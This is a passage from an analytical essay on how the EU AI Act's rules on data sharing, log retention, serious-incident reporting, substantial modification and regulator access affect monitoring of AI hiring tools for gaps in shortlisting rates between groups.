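Article 72 refers to data that "may be provided by deployers", and Article 26 requires deployers to inform providers "where relevant". Neither clearly obliges an employer, as deployer, to share its hiring decisions with the provider. A provider that hosts the tool has the CVs and the scores but usually can't see who was interviewed or hired. If the tool runs on the employer's own servers, the provider may see none of this data.

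Employers may not notice the problem. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an adviser who helps deployers prepare for the Act reports that many of them read the duties of providers and conclude that evidence is "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's experience, but if it is typical, a supplier could be waiting for data from employers who believe the supplier is doing the monitoring.

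The Act is firmer about the other end of the supply chain, where Article 25 requires a written agreement between the supplier of a high-risk system and any company whose model or components it builds in. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. Punzi and colleagues, who wrote a compliance checklist for recruitment tools with staff of a partner bank, still expect problems when a supplier builds its tool on another company's language model. The supplier is responsible for the whole system but may not get enough information about the model to show that the system complies, which leaves the employer with even less information.

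No comparable rule obliges the employer and the supplier to agree on what data to share, so their contract has to settle it. To monitor demographic parity, the employer would need to send only four numbers per post: how many people from each of the two groups applied, and how many from each the tool shortlisted. Sending only totals would also respect Article 4a.

The problem largely disappears if the employer is also the provider, and employers can become providers more easily than they may expect. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs probably turns it into a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider then has to share known weaknesses and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that adds a fairness shield might also become the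 provider, because software that reverses a tool's decisions could count as a substantial modification. A monitor that only reads the decisions shouldn't have this effect, because it leaves the tool unchanged.

### Logs that can disappear too soon

Any monitor relies on logs. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* page reproduces the purposes that logs must serve, which include identifying risks, post-market monitoring and the deployer's own monitoring. But the Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. A hiring tool's log might record the time of each request and any error messages but not the score. That log couldn't be used to measure a gap between groups, and it arguably fails to serve the purposes in Article 12.

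appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide recommends logging each use of the model together with details about it, and it treats drift detection as a form of post-market monitoring. That is sensible advice, but a drift detector that compares this month's applications with last year's can miss a change in how the tool treats one group. To catch that, the monitor needs the decisions and the applicants' groups.

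A provider has to keep only the logs under its control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* page, which reproduces the Act's list. The employer has the same duty for the logs it controls. Logs must be kept for at least six months, while providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years, according to Flux Point Studios, a software vendor. A hiring tool's documentation could therefore outlast the logs of its decisions by more than nine years.

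Six months of logs is too little for most of the calculations a monitor would make. An employer with 1,000 applications a year would hold logs for about 500 at any one time, fewer than the 590 that the ordinary test needs to detect a 10-point gap in shortlisting rates. A monitor can't calculate true positive rates if it takes a year to find out whether a new employee was a good choice, because the record of the decision may be gone by then. The COMPAS monitor would not have calculated any rates with only six months of logs.

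Six months is only the minimum, though. The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that an employer using a tool to predict job success must keep the logs until someone can judge that success. But data protection law forbids the employer to keep personal data longer than necessary. A monitor eases this conflict by keeping totals after the employer deletes the individual records. Nobody can then recalculate the totals, so a regulator has to trust whoever produced them. An outside body could reduce this problem by checking the totals before the employer deletes the logs.

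### When a gap becomes a serious incident

The definition of a serious incident in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to property. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool should therefore qualify. The supplier must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the supplier or the employer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is two days for a "widespread infringement", which covers some unlawful practices that affect people in several member states.

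These deadlines suit a sudden failure better than a statistical gap. Article 73 allows for doubt about whether the AI system caused the breach, but it has no provision for doubt about whether a breach occurred. A fairness alarm usually leaves that second doubt, because the employer may be able to justify the gap.

If every alarm started the 15-day reporting period, authorities would receive many reports of false alarms. A supplier that tested a fair tool separately at 50 employers once a year, at the usual 5% level, would get two or three false alarms a year on average. Waiting until a court had found discrimination would make the report years too late to be useful. A workable rule would fall between these, for example by requiring the supplier to report if the gap is statistically clear and a prompt investigation finds no good reason for it.

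The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on such questions by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*), but it is unclear whether the Commission has issued one. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, which had already drawn broad criticism from industry.

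The reporting rule also gives suppliers a reason not to monitor. A supplier that measures gaps between groups every day may become aware of a breach and have to report it, while one that never measures them can say it was unaware. The post-market monitoring duty should prevent this, but only if regulators treat a monitoring plan without group rates as inadequate.

A monitor is more clearly useful once an investigation has begun. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. A monitor's dated records of each version's decisions would help preserve the evidence.

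### When an update makes a different system

A supplier must reassess its system after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change after release that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Between assessments, the supplier may rely on evidence about the old version only if the updated version still counts as the same system.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) shows how difficult it can be to decide whether a modified system is still the same system, using the example of a hospital tool that prioritizes emergency patients. An outbreak of a respiratory disease mainly affects older people, so the supplier retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints to reduce differences by age. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The supplier insists that it is still the same system because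 its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps the same function and commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and meets those commitments to the same degree. By this test, the new fairness constraints probably make the hospital's tool a different system, unless the supplier had planned for them. This discourages suppliers from correcting gaps, since they may then have to pay for a new assessment. But the Act's definition also excludes planned changes, so a supplier could describe in its original documentation how it will respond to an alarm, for example by reweighting the training data within stated limits.

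A monitor can help apply Ferrario's test, but only roughly. Measured rates always vary a little, so if the test required exactly the same level, the tool would count as a new system almost every month. Real changes are also hard to confirm. In the running example, an employer would need about 4,450 applications before an update and as many after it to show, with the usual 80% power, that the update had widened the gap from 10 to 15 points. At 1,000 applications a year, collecting them would take almost nine years.

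Pooling data from many employers would be faster, but Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test of its own for whether two copies of a stand-alone system in use at the same time count as the same system. Fifty employers may rent one hiring tool but give it different instructions, so finding no unfairness at 49 of them wouldn't prove much about the fiftieth.

### What a monitor's record can show a regulator

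Suppliers of hiring tools assess their own compliance before release, so a regulator may be the first outsider to examine the evidence. That regulator will usually be a national market surveillance authority, but it will be the Commission's AI Office if the same company or group of companies developed both the tool and the general-purpose model behind it. National authorities still supervise employers who only use such a tool.

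Public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can also obtain documents. Under Article 77, as amended by the Omnibus, they send their request to the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the supplier or the employer if necessary. If the documents don't settle the matter, these bodies can ask the authority to arrange a test of the system. These powers could help a rejected applicant who can't calculate shortlisting rates. However, the right covers documents created or maintained under the Act, so a monitor's results would be easier to obtain if the monitor is part of the supplier's official plan than if an employer installed it voluntarily.

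The record would answer some of a regulator's questions much better than others:

| Question | What the record can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone monitor the tool in use? | Dated figures for the whole period | That the measure and the frequency were adequate |
| Did the groups have different shortlisting rates? | The rates, with their uncertainty | That the difference was unlawful, or that its absence made the tool lawful |
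| Did the tool stay within the supplier's own limits? | Every departure from a threshold set in advance | That the threshold was strict enough |
| When did the supplier or the employer learn of a problem? | When the alarm sounded and who received it | That there was no problem earlier, when data were scarce |
| Did the correction work? | The rates before and after each version | That the correction caused the improvement |
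| Was human oversight effective? | Which warnings the overseer received and what she did | How many unfair decisions she missed in files without a warning |
| Is this still the system that the supplier assessed? | Version numbers and large changes in the rates | Whether a change counts as a substantial modification |

A monitor probably has the most legal force in the third row. A 10-point gap doesn't in itself break any rule in the Act. But if the supplier promises in its documentation that the gap will be no more than 5 points, a clear and lasting gap of 10 gives the supplier reason to think that the system no longer complies, and so to take corrective action. A supplier can avoid this, however, by promising less.

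Under Article 82, an authority can order measures against a system that endangers fundamental rights, even if the system has a perfect record and meets every requirement of the Act.

Guidance and standards could settle much of the dispute about what the Act requires. The guidance on monitoring plans should specify whether the plan for a hiring tool has to include rates by group, how often the supplier has to calculate them and which figures employers have to send. The incident guidance should specify when a gap is clear enough to report. A standard on bias could at least define the common measures, so that two suppliers who report the same measure calculate it the same way.

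Whether Article 14 can require a monitor would remain an open question. Establishing that it can would take evidence that overseers catch more unfair decisions with a monitor than with cheaper checks, such as running each CV twice, and a court that accepts this as the standard for effective oversight. Regulators could find out what suppliers do before either exists. In 2028, an authority could request the monitoring plans for the hiring tools in its country and count how many report a shortlisting rate for women and men.
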